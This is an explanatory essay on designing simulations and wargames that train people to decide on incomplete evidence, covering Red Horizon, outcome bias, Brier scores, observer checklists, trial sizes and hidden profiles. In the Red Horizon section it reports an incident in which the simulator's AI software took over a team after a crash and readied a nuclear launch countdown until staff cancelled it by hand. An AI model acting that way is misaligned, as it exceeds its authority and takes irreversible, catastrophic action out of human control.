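# Simulations and wargames for training people to act on incomplete and changing evidence

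## What these simulations are and what they are meant to teach

In a decision-training simulation, people face an invented situation, receive part of the evidence and have to choose before the rest arrives. Armies have run such exercises for two centuries, and governments, companies and hospitals now run them too. Some take an afternoon around a table. Longer ones take several days, and participants start with different briefings, commit to decisions and deal with the consequences. Afterwards they go back over their reasoning, both in writing and in a debrief, a structured, non-punitive review of specific events by the people who took part.

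These exercises are for people who must act on incomplete evidence. A doctor starts treatment before the laboratory sends its results. An intelligence analyst tells a minister how likely an attack is, based on reports that contradict each other. An AI evaluator, meaning a person who tests an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards and reports what the results support, may have to write a conclusion while some tests are still running. Their daily work tells them little about how well they reasoned, because the outcome may take months to appear and a single good outcome may be luck. Sometimes the action also makes it impossible to tell whether the judgement was right. If the analyst's warning leads to doubled guards and no attack comes, she cannot tell whether the warning prevented an attack or was wrong.

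Emergencies add a further difficulty because they are rare. The ICONS Project, a University of Maryland group that runs simulations for government agencies, notes in *Crisis Management* that day-to-day operations leave little room to rehearse for emergencies and that staff seldom meet enough real ones to build up experience. It quotes John Raser, who in 1969 compared the case with those of pilots, medical students and gunners and argued that where people cannot practise on the real thing, "simulations are the obvious answer". A simulation can give people faster and clearer feedback than their jobs do, but the feedback is about an invented world. Raser's comparison is not quite exact, because a gunner's practice target behaves much as a real one does, whereas an invented crisis behaves as its writers believe crises behave.

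### Four formats

People use the names of these exercises loosely, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) states that there is no single accepted definition of wargaming. The formats are easier to tell apart by what participants do and whether their decisions change what happens next than by their names.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a scenario, usually within a day. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic and an advanced version. In the basic version, the scenario stays fixed and a facilitator takes the group through a list of problems. In the advanced version, the organisers introduce new information or events, called injects, at planned moments. An inject might be a written message or a simulated telephone call. The story also changes somewhat in response to the group's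 decisions. In both versions, participants mostly describe what they would do.

In a wargame, people make decisions against opponents or events, and those decisions change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires a wargame to have human players who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. Friction can come from a live opponent, scarce resources, negotiation between players with different goals, or incomplete and conflicting information. Information is asymmetric when different players lack different pieces of it and no one has all of it. Someone or something must also determine what each action achieves, which is called adjudication. Designers disagree about how far fixed rules should bind the umpire.

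A crisis simulation is a wargame about a fast-moving emergency, in which participants usually play officials with names, superiors and rivals. The University of Kentucky's Patterson School of Diplomacy runs one every year. *Over the Horizon*, written by one of the school's professors for World Politics Review, describes students making decisions under stress, with asymmetric information and too little sleep. In that year's scenario, cartel gunmen attacked a Las Vegas casino. Teachers also run smaller versions in ordinary classrooms. An essay reviewed by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, calls for three things: players who take their roles seriously, too little information and time, and an all-knowing group of organisers who script the scenario and answer questions.

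In a live exercise, people do the work itself, or something close to it, in real time. In FEMA's functional exercise, headquarters staff run communications and command, while the movement of crews and equipment is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, the crews may actually deploy. This format is the most realistic for practising with radios and ambulances, but it can leave surprisingly little room for judgement. According to FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), controllers typically work from a master list of events that keeps participants within set boundaries, and planners may prepare spare events, or injects, to prompt an action that participants have not taken. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes exercises, which generally evaluate how well people follow their training and plans, from wargames, which encourage them to decide independently.

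The categories overlap. FEMA classes both games and tabletop exercises as discussion-based, and NATO Allied Command Transformation counts a guided seminar as the loosest kind of wargame. A label therefore gives little information about an exercise, and it is more useful to ask whether participants' earlier choices change the situation they face later. People who only describe a decision don't face its consequences, so they never find out that it was a mistake and have to reverse it. Discovering and reversing mistakes is a large part of what people need to practise when they train to act on changing evidence.

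### Training people, testing a plan, exploring a question

The UK Ministry of Defence lists three reasons for running these exercises: to educate and train people, to test plans, and to inform a decision by exploring how a situation might develop. An exercise can do one of these well and show almost nothing about the others.

One of the ministry's own cases is a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France, which Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel with 42 ships in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The game worked well as a test of the plan, since it exposed a fault that the planners could then correct, but it gave no evidence that any officer who took part reasoned better afterwards.

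Organisers who want to teach players to cope with a confused chain of command will confuse it on purpose. If the players then start a war by mistake, they may learn a great deal, but the game provides no evidence of how real headquarters behave. NATO Allied Command Transformation also warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive, because different people will make different decisions.

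Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to choose one primary objective, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for a decision. The college later had trouble combining two more similar purposes, teaching a skill and measuring it. From 2022 to 2024 it used a crisis planning exercise to check whether its degree programme had taught what it promised. *Using Crisis Action Planning Exercises to Assess Program Learning Outcomes* (Post and Rosen, 2024) reports that an assessor can watch people compare options and share information, which an exam does not show. But the exercise required a lot of resources, assessors struggled to observe individuals, and the design did not fit well with what they wanted to measure. Post and Rosen concluded that the drawbacks currently outweighed the advantages.

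Training is the oldest use of wargames. In the 1820s a Prussian officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for a *Kriegsspiel*, or wargame, that represented the movement of troops. When the Chief of the Prussian General Staff, General von Müffling, saw it in 1824, he said "This is training for war!" and introduced it to the army. Other armies copied it, and staff colleges made it part of an officer's education. Military interest fell after the Second World War, partly because operations research, the mathematical analysis of military problems, seemed to have worked so well. By the time interest revived, wargaming had spread beyond the military. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations now run wargames, and medicine has separately developed simulations that use mannequins and actors in place of patients.

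### Red Horizon, from briefing to debrief

Red Horizon is a weekend-long crisis simulation that the Negotiation Task Force, a group at Harvard University's Davis Center, first ran in 2018. It took about a year to build. According to the Davis Center, seventeen designers, case writers and researchers studied how the governments involved make decisions and turned the results into simulation models, and thirty more "wargame specialists" joined to run the technology and the rooms. About seventy military officers, officials, scholars and students play in four teams, representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO. Players don't have to play their own side, and in one run a US Navy rear admiral played the president of China.

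The first run began with a briefing. In the scenario advertised in Russia Matters' *Red Horizon*, the Kim dynasty in North Korea has fallen and Chinese forces have moved in to restore order. North Korean generals who control nuclear weapons are rumoured to be defecting, but nobody knows to whom, and the intelligence is unreliable. Meanwhile, NATO is preparing a huge naval manoeuvre and Russia's Northern Fleet has gone on high alert. Each player then receives a private memorandum that mixes political, organisational and personal goals, so teammates may want different things.

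Players also know different things. McGee, reporting for the Middlebury Institute on a run she calls Red Horizon 2019, spoke to a student who played the Russian president's chief of staff. He felt that he had the whole picture on his own side and could advise anyone, but he had no power to give orders. Another student, who played the head of Russian military intelligence, had to keep the president and the defence chiefs informed, so what the president knew depended partly on what she chose to pass on.

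Play lasted from eight on Saturday morning until eight at night. Arvid Bell, who directs the exercise, says in a Harvard International Review interview, *On Post-Soviet Conflict and Simulating Negotiations*, that his staff decorate dozens of rooms as political and military headquarters. Screens show where each side's ships and aircraft are. If the Americans move bombers, the other teams can see this and must work out what it means. The Americans may later learn from simulated intelligence that another country misread their signal, and then they have to change their strategy. Players can also negotiate written agreements or take a dispute to the UN Security Council. In the run that McGee reported on, Russia used the council's last session to back a resolution from the Europeans and the Americans, which left China isolated. Players do not take turns. To meet a foreign counterpart, a player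 has to "fly" there, which in the 2022 run meant half an hour in a closed room.

Most large wargames have a control team, the organisers who release injects, play absent parties and keep the exercise running. Red Horizon has many staff but no control team to approve or reject moves. Bell and Bollfrass (2022) defend this choice in *To Hell with the Cell* as closer to a real crisis. Without such a team, events can surprise everyone. During the 2018 run, the monitoring system in the American operations room crashed. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes what followed. The crash had let the simulator's AI software take over the American side, with winning as its goal. When an analyst restarted the computer, the screen showed every American nuclear missile aimed at Russia and China and a clock counting down from fifty seconds. Players shouted questions about how to shut it down, whether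 the Russians and Chinese could see it, and how to signal an error. A wargame specialist cancelled the launches by hand, system by system, with about five seconds left.

In 2018, the Russian, Chinese and NATO players spent Saturday afternoon negotiating. They learned how close they had come to a nuclear strike only in the debrief, which was scheduled for Sunday from eight until three.

Later runs kept the three-day pattern. *Lessons from the Negotiation Task Force's Red Horizon Exercise*, by Manve, who played Poland's foreign minister, describes the 2022 run. The first day included a class on negotiation and a practice deal over a pipeline. The Russian players arranged meetings with Manve's team but did not turn up, the Americans announced a deal with Russia without consulting their allies, and a real Gmail outage cut the NATO team off from other groups for much of the day. On the third day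 the players reviewed events in their own teams and then all together.

Players speak warmly of Red Horizon. One participant in 2022 practised handling "incomplete and contradictory information" and deciding quickly, according to CNS (2023), the nonproliferation centre that sponsored her. But another, in 2019, complained that with so many moving parts the main issues "got lost in the weeds". These reports describe how the weekend felt, and they appear mostly on the pages of its hosts and sponsors. They are good evidence that Red Horizon creates realistic confusion, but only weak evidence that people leave it better at handling confusion.

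In *Episode 10* of fp21's foreign policy podcast, Bell's collaborator Alexander Bollfrass raised a related worry that an exercise that feels real but has the wrong structure might teach false lessons. Bell answered that designers must first decide specifically what people should take away, including at least one skill, and then build the difficulty to match. Red Horizon's designers, for example, set traps in the communication between political and military staff because they want players to practise that communication. Choosing the lessons beforehand guards against a vague exercise, but not against a designer who is mistaken about how the world works.

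### The skills, and the errors that hide them

Training of this kind tends to exercise the same few skills, and Red Horizon exercises most of them. Players have to notice what information is missing and go and get it, as the NATO team did when it gave up on fruitless appointments with the Russians and dealt with them at the Security Council instead. They have to revise their beliefs when new evidence arrives, and revise them more when that evidence would be very surprising if the old belief were true. They have to choose when to act, because waiting brings information but also lets others move first. They also have to reverse decisions, which is often hardest because a leader who has persuaded twenty people to follow a plan must then tell them to stop.

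The remaining skill is to state a probability, such as "about 70 per cent", where most people say "likely". Russia Matters did not list this skill among the aims of the 2018 run. The omission matters because a vague belief is almost impossible to check, since "likely" is consistent with any outcome.

Once people state probabilities, others can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred different events, roughly seventy should occur. If only fifty do, that person is overconfident. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, because an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. A weekend exercise with four or five big decisions also supplies far too few forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains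 on three days out of ten, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell people which days they will need an umbrella.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known, makes it hard to learn from past decisions. Admiral Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that its players had fought the war with Japan in so many ways beforehand that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikaze attacks. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes him in support of wargaming. He may have been right, but he was speaking five years after the war, and when players have imagined many wars, the one that came true is easy to remember as the one everybody expected. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in any debrief, where players who know the ending feel that they saw it coming.

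Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. The American countdown illustrates this. The team restarted its computer without knowing why it had crashed, and avoided disaster by five seconds. Judged by the result, the team did well. If the specialist had worked a little more slowly, the same choices would have looked reckless, even though the team would have known no more or less when making them. The fair questions are what the team could have found out before the restart, and what it should have told Moscow and Beijing once the clock appeared.

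Outcome bias also affects how people play. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decision in a wargame because they fear being judged for making the wrong one. They expect, perhaps correctly, that their superiors will look at the outcome. Such players will wait for complete evidence, so the exercise reinforces the habit it was meant to correct.

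## Setting the aim, the format and the measure of success

To free players from the fear of being judged by the result, organisers have to decide beforehand what they will judge instead, and tell the players. Before choosing a format or a measure, the designer has to define the aim as behaviour an observer can see, such as asking where a report came from or cancelling an order given an hour earlier. "Decide better under uncertainty" is too vague an aim because nobody can watch a person doing it.

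### From an aim to an event

In the 1990s, psychologists working on aircrew training developed the event-based approach to training. The designer chooses a skill, plans an event that calls for it and, before anyone plays, writes down what a good response looks like. *Promoting Teamwork* (Rosen, Salas and colleagues, 2008) adapts the method for junior doctors in emergency medicine.

Their version has eight steps. The designer chooses a small number of skills, turns them into objectives that an observer can measure, and picks a medical setting in which the skills matter. The designer then specifies what a person must know, do and feel to meet the objectives, the events that will call for these things, and the responses that count as good. The designer makes a checklist from these and writes the script last. A designer who starts with the story has to work out afterwards what it can teach, though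 starting there may feel more natural because the story is the enjoyable part.

In their example, a 55-year-old man collapses while visiting someone in the emergency department. Staff who know the script play the nurse and the technician. As the junior doctor comes in, the nurse starts shouting orders. The doctor should say that she is leading, check the man's breathing and pulse, and call for more help. Later the technician presses on the chest too lightly and at only 40 compressions a minute, and the doctor should notice and show him how to do it properly. When he says he is too tired to go on, she should give the job to someone else. An observer marks each response as present or absent, and uses a separate column for anything the doctor did only after an instructor coached her.

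Rosen and colleagues treat a missing response as a sign that the doctor lacks the skill. That is often true, but she may have seen the poor compressions and judged something else more urgent, so someone should ask her afterwards. They also advise against testing every skill in one scenario, because observers can rate only a few things reliably and feedback works best when it is limited to a few points.

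Resuscitation suits this method because doctors largely agree on the right steps. But a decision on incomplete evidence may have several defensible answers, and a checklist that accepts only one will mark good judgements as wrong. The designer can avoid this by specifying what people should check, record and communicate, and letting them reach their own conclusion. The table below applies this approach to an invented exercise in which a team of intelligence analysts advises a minister about a possible attack.

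| Skill | Planned event | Good response, written down beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what is missing | Three reports of troop movements arrive without dates | Within 20 minutes, the team asks when each source saw the troops |
| Revising a belief | A new image shows the suspected barracks empty | The team states a new probability of attack and records the reason |
| Acting in time | The minister must decide about extra guards by noon, and the next report will arrive at two | The team gives advice before noon, with a probability and a note of what would change it |
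| Reversing a decision | After the guards have moved, the main source admits that he invented his report | The team withdraws the warning or gives other grounds for it, and tells everyone who acted on it |

The last response allows the team to keep its warning if other evidence supports it, but not to stay silent, as a team that has already persuaded a minister may be tempted to do.

### One afternoon or several days

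A short drill like the resuscitation needs one learner, a few actors and a room. It works better than a long exercise when the skill is narrow and people need many attempts with feedback after each. Someone learning to express her beliefs as probabilities will gain more from forty short questions than from a weekend exercise in which she states four probabilities.

A drill leaves little time for evidence to change after people have committed themselves. In an exercise lasting several days, a report that seemed reliable on Friday can prove unreliable on Sunday, after the team has built a plan on it. People also get tired and may stop checking the evidence. Shifts change too, so a night team inherits a conclusion from colleagues who may not have passed on their doubts. An exercise meant to prepare people for any of these problems needs to last several days.

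Long exercises also give people time to learn the exercise itself, which makes any improvement harder to interpret. In *Measurement of Command/Control Staff Performance in Tactical Training Environments*, McCluskey, Fowlkes and colleagues followed the artillery staffs of two US Army divisions through exercises planned to last 48 hours, one in October 1997 and one in January 1998. Observers scored the staffs on event-based checklists. In one division, the share of correct responses rose from about 35 per cent on the first day to about 75 per cent on the third. In the other, it stayed at about 65 per cent throughout. The researchers suggest that the second division may have done a similar exercise more recently. If they are right, part of the first division's gain came from getting used to the set-up, and a one-day exercise with newcomers might measure little besides how well they adjust to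 it. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

The number of teams affects how much the organisers can control. With one team, or several playing the same scenario in separate rooms, every team meets every planned event, and the organisers can compare responses. Teams that play against each other surprise each other in ways no script can, as when Red Horizon's players misread one another's bombers. But one team's move may prevent an event planned for another. Opposing teams therefore suit an aim such as signalling to a rival, while parallel teams are better for measuring how people handle a particular piece of evidence.

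If the aim is for people from different offices to learn who does what, a discussion is enough. If they have to practise reversing a decision, their moves must have consequences, and someone has to work out those consequences while the players wait.

Groups should be small enough that nobody can sit silently through the day and one observer can follow what happens. The artillery exercises had four to eight people in each section of the staff, with one observer for each section under study. The number of staff needed rises quickly. Four teams of five, with an observer each and a control team of three, need seven staff for twenty players. Over three days, that is 21 days of staff time, not counting the months of writing. Playing around the clock would roughly double the staff time.

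### Where experienced designers agree

Little experimental evidence exists to guide these choices, so designers mostly rely on experience. Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues collected that experience in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*, a 2024 preprint. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their views separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. In the first round, 16 researchers and professionals named 40 features of discussion-based exercises. After two more rounds, they had agreed on 29.

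The experts considered clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief critically important. They agreed that fidelity (how closely an exercise resembles the real setting) and the explicit use of decision-making tools were not essential. They disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have and how actively facilitators should step in. They also disagreed about how far to hold players accountable, so the study gives no settled advice about players who avoid decisions for fear of blame.

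This is the opinion of sixteen experts, and it does not show how any feature affects participants. They can agree and still be wrong, especially as few of them have seen their own exercises tested in a controlled way. Wallace and colleagues consulted experts partly because good design is hard to test experimentally.

The finding about fidelity also covers only discussion-based exercises, so it does not count against Red Horizon's decorated headquarters. Rosen and colleagues hold that people are more likely to use skills on the job if they practise them in similar surroundings. The two positions are compatible because doctors need to practise physical tasks, such as feeling for a pulse, that are not part of a discussion around a table. For training people to weigh evidence, realism probably matters most in the evidence itself. Reports should arrive late, contradict each other and contain the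 kinds of error found in real reports. A designer with a small budget should spend it on making the reports realistic before buying screens for the walls.

### Why a good result proves little

Scoring an exercise by its result, such as whether the team stopped the attack or saved the patient, is easiest but can lead to outcome bias, which experiments have shown is hard to resist.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation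 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds and the students knew them.

Every student saw both versions at different points in the list, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller. Even so, the students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of the 140 matched pairs and the failed version higher in only 9 per cent. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

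In the medical cases, the students may have suspected that the physician had missed something, so Baron and Hershey ran a further experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the safe $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A debrief that reveals what would have happened under the other choice can therefore distort judgement in the same way.

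*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (*d*), was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it should not, the effect was still 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.21 and 1.08. The replication used a single scenario, so its numbers may not apply to other kinds of decision.

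Results are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome may be a clue that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Organisers of an exercise need such clues less, because they wrote the evidence and can record who received it and when. They can also hide the result from the judges. Observers should rate each response as it happens, and anyone who rates a decision later should see the record only up to the moment of choice. Asking raters to ignore the ending is unlikely to be enough, because people who believed they should ignore it still failed to.

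Results are also a weak measure because an exercise produces few of them. McCluskey and colleagues note that an end result, such as the number of artillery missions a staff completes, depends on many uncontrolled factors. A drop in that number may indicate a problem without identifying its cause. The same two days yielded far more checklist marks, over 2,300 in each division.

### Checklists and agreement between observers

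When the organisers of the artillery exercises released a report that a unit had met enemy tanks, the observer opened a checklist for that event. It covered whether the staff had plotted the report on the map, brought it to the attention of the officer in charge, passed it on, and compared it with their plan for the coming decisions. The observer marked each item as yes, no, not applicable or no opportunity. Other checklists covered events that the players started themselves, such as a briefing at a change of shift, so the observer had to watch for them.

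Such detail helps to find the fault. Over the three days, the staff who controlled the guns became good at sending out missions but remained poor at reporting what happened afterwards, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. However, about 31 per cent of the items were not applicable or missing, mostly because they concerned unit movements that never took place in the exercise. The organisers could have caught much of this by checking the checklist against the script beforehand.

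A score is of little use if a different observer would have given a different one. Rosen and colleagues argue that yes-or-no items help because observers don't have to judge how well someone did something. That is plausible, but the designer still has to check it by having two people score the same team independently. Each section in the artillery exercises had only one observer, with an hour's training, and McCluskey and colleagues left the reliability of the checklists to later studies.

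The percentage of items on which two observers agree is misleading when most answers are yes, because they would often agree by chance. If each observer marked yes at random on 90 per cent of items, they would agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 91 per cent is halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures this fraction, is 0.5.

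### Information sought and beliefs revised

Much of what matters in a decision can't be seen. For example, an analyst who is monitoring a doubtful source looks the same as one who has forgotten about it. Planned events can make such behaviour observable, and *Application of an Event-Based Situation Awareness Methodology* gives monitoring the environment as an example. The designer of an exercise can hold back a fact that the decision depends on, then record who asks for it and whether they ask before or after committing to a decision. A team could score well on a raw count of questions by asking for everything, so it makes sense to count only questions whose answers could have changed the decision.

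When a team fails, the organisers also need to know where it went wrong. Laurila-Pant, Pihlajamäki and colleagues (2023), in *A protocol for analysing the role of shared situational awareness and decision-making*, divide the response to a disaster into becoming aware of the situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. People may go back for more information while they are making sense of the situation or deciding. The scheme also separates the data a team has from how its members interpret it. An observer using it can distinguish between a team that never received a report, one that misread it, and one that understood it but did not act. The scheme comes from a review of earlier research on disaster management, and is better treated as a guide to what to observe than as a tested scale. Medical simulation does not offer such a scale either. Evans et al. (2025) write that it has yet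 to adopt an effective framework for measuring how teams build a shared understanding.

Revision is easier to measure if players state their beliefs in numbers. Each player records a probability, and the time, before and after an event. The organisers can then see whether the belief moved, in which direction and how quickly. They have to decide in advance which direction is right, because almost any movement can be made to look sensible afterwards. How far a belief should move depends on how much better one explanation predicts the new evidence than another does. Calculating this is known as Bayesian updating.

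The designer should also include at least one event that calls for no change, such as a dramatic message that repeats an old report. Without it, a team that changes its mind at every message would get full marks for revision.

### The Brier score

Results are more useful when there are many of them and people have stated their expectations as probabilities. The Brier score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

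Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 0.70, and seven of them happen. The gap is 0.30 for each of the seven that happened and 0.70 for each of the three that did not. The squares are 0.09 and 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The table compares this score with those of three other forecasters.

| Stated probability | Squared gap, seven events that happened | Squared gap, three that did not | Brier score |
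|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for all ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 for all ten | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for all ten | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 0.90 for the seven, 0.30 for the three | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.034 |

The person who said 0.95 each time was right more often than not but still did worse than someone who said 0.50 throughout, because the three confident mistakes added so much to the score. The last forecaster did best by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance and states the probability *q* can expect a score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7.

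With few forecasts, luck can easily reverse the ranking. If ten unrelated events each have a 70 per cent chance, at least nine of them will happen about 15 times in 100, and then a person who said 0.95 for each event beats a person who said 0.70. With only five events, the person who said 0.95 wins about 17 times in 100. Forecasts in an exercise are rarely unrelated, since several may depend on the same hidden fact, so they carry less information than their number suggests. A player may also score badly because the designer chose events that would be unlikely in real life.

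A weekend exercise has too few events to establish one person's calibration. Pooling twenty players' scores helps less than it seems to, because they all forecast the same events and one surprise affects everyone's score. Organisers who want to measure calibration should give players a separate set of a hundred or more short questions with known answers. They can still use the Brier score in the exercise itself to start a conversation about a confident mistake.

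### How many teams a trial needs

To find out whether an exercise improves decisions, researchers have to compare participants with similar people who did something else. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.5, so the average trained person does better than about 69 per cent of untrained people. If the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect (80 per cent power) and accept the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people. That gives about 63, and a small correction brings it to 64.

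This calculation assumes that people's scores are independent, but teammates hear the same arguments and live through the same events, so their scores tend to be alike and each extra member adds less information. If the correlation within teams is 0.2 and each team has five members, the researchers have to multiply the number of people per group by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, which raises it to about 116. Rounding up to whole teams gives 24 teams per group and 240 people altogether. If the measure gives each team a single score, as a team checklist does, the researchers count teams instead of people in the first calculation, and each group needs 64 teams.

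Trials of expensive training are often much smaller. *ESSAI* (Hörmann, Soll and colleagues, 2003) tested a course meant to improve airline pilots' situational awareness. Eight crews of two took the course and eight took a normal simulator session. With the same assumed correlation, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 1.1 or larger. Testing the pilots before as well as after the training made the trial more sensitive, but it could still have missed a moderate benefit.

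An exercise in which all the teams play each other is even harder to test, because everyone in it shares one set of events. If each run has seventy players, as in Red Horizon, and the correlation between them is only 0.05, the same calculation gives about 285 people per group. That is five full weekend runs for the trained group and five for the comparison group, and the true requirement would be higher because there are so few separate runs.

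Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's scores before training. If those scores correlate at 0.6 with scores after training, the adjustment cuts the required sample by about a third. Short drills make the remaining teams easier to recruit, since 24 teams can each give up an afternoon more easily than three days. An organiser with only four teams can still use the checklists to give players feedback and find faults in the scenario, but cannot expect them to show whether the training worked.

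## Deciding who knows what and when they learn it

Once the designer has written down the responses that observers will look for, the scenario has to make those responses possible and necessary. Players don't need to ask colleagues anything if they all receive the same file, and they don't have to change their minds if that file is complete on the first morning. The designer therefore needs a table of who knows which facts and a schedule of when new evidence arrives before writing the story.

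### A table of facts and roles

In an invented exercise, thirty people in a town have the same stomach infection. Five plants, including one in Easton, packed the salad they may have eaten. The players are the town's director of public health, a hospital doctor, a food inspector and the manager of the Easton plant. The director must decide whether to close that plant. The table lists what each player knows by mid-morning.

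| Fact | Director | Doctor | Inspector | Manager | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty people have the same infection, and one of five plants is the source | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Easton failed its last hygiene inspection (from an anonymous caller) | yes | – | – | – | no |
| All five plants passed their last inspection | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Most patients interviewed ate Easton's salad, and the doctor sent her interview notes to the regional health office on Monday | – | yes | – | – | yes |
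| A regional bulletin names Easton, based on notes that arrived on Monday | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| If the plant closes, reopening it takes five days | – | – | – | yes | yes |

The inspector's bulletin seems to confirm the doctor's interviews, but it was based on them. This is the most important conclusion, and it does not appear in any row. The doctor hasn't seen the bulletin and the inspector doesn't know where the notes came from, so they can work this out only by talking to each other.

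The director has a false fact, which the inspector can correct if the director mentions the call. Every false fact needs someone or something that can expose it, because otherwise players learn only that the organisers can deceive them.

The designer can test the table by giving a colleague a single column and asking for a decision. If the colleague reaches the conclusion that was supposed to require discussion, the players won't need to talk. The designer also needs to check, for each row, who would want that fact and whether they would have any reason to ask for it.

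### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

To keep players from seeing the answer before they share information, a designer has to control which facts each player gets. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. An even deal might give each person three facts for A and two for B, in which case all three prefer A before anyone speaks. To hide the answer, the designer has to give everybody all four facts for B and the same single fact for A, then divide the other six facts for A among them, two each. Each person now sees three facts for A and four for B, although the group as a whole has seven for A and four for B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

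Stasser and Titus had 228 students meet in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read all the points, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The members could have pieced together A's full description by talking, but only 18 per cent of the 38 groups that reached a decision chose A.

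The researchers had told all the students that others in their group might have information they lacked, so a similar announcement at the start of an exercise is unlikely to be enough. Disagreement did not help either. In some groups, the researchers gave two members descriptions that favoured B and two members descriptions that favoured C, hoping the argument would bring out the missing facts, but only two of those 17 groups chose A. All seven groups that chose A when the facts were divided happened to include at least two people who preferred A from the start.

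Part of the explanation is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know will come up about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current choice. Students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussions than before, and most of them had read those points beforehand.

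Later experiments have confirmed the pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 studies in a meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups also mentioned more shared facts than private ones, by about two standard deviations. They made better decisions when they mentioned a larger proportion of their private facts.

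*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports on groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts they all knew than about private ones, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. An observer who wants a quick measure of a team's discussion can therefore tick private facts off a list as they come up.

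A group may still fail after hearing every fact, because people give less weight to evidence against a choice they have already made. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, propose that groups have to get both intensity and bias right when discussing and processing information. So the observer should record whether someone mentioned a private fact and whether it changed anyone's stated probability. A designer who wants to make pooling information harder can ask each player to send the director a recommendation before the group meets.

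Pooling information is probably easier in an exercise with roles than it was in the 1985 experiment, where the students had a short task and could not tell who had which fact. A director who wants to know about hygiene inspections can guess that the inspector would know. Sharing everything is also not always the right goal in real organisations. Laurila-Pant and colleagues note that each agency responding to a disaster needs the information that matters for its own role, while the authority in charge needs all that is available. In their scheme, people's understanding also depends on how reliable they think their information is. If the inspector reports that a bulletin names Easton but not what the bulletin was based on, the director cannot judge how reliable the claim is.

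How well players know each other also affects how they use the evidence. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a detective task. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when every member had all the clues, but groups containing people who knew each other did best when each member had only some of the critical clues. The researchers concluded that strangers combined their opinions, whereas acquaintances pooled their information. An organiser who compares a team of colleagues with a team of strangers may therefore be measuring familiarity more than skill.

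### Secrets in the papal election

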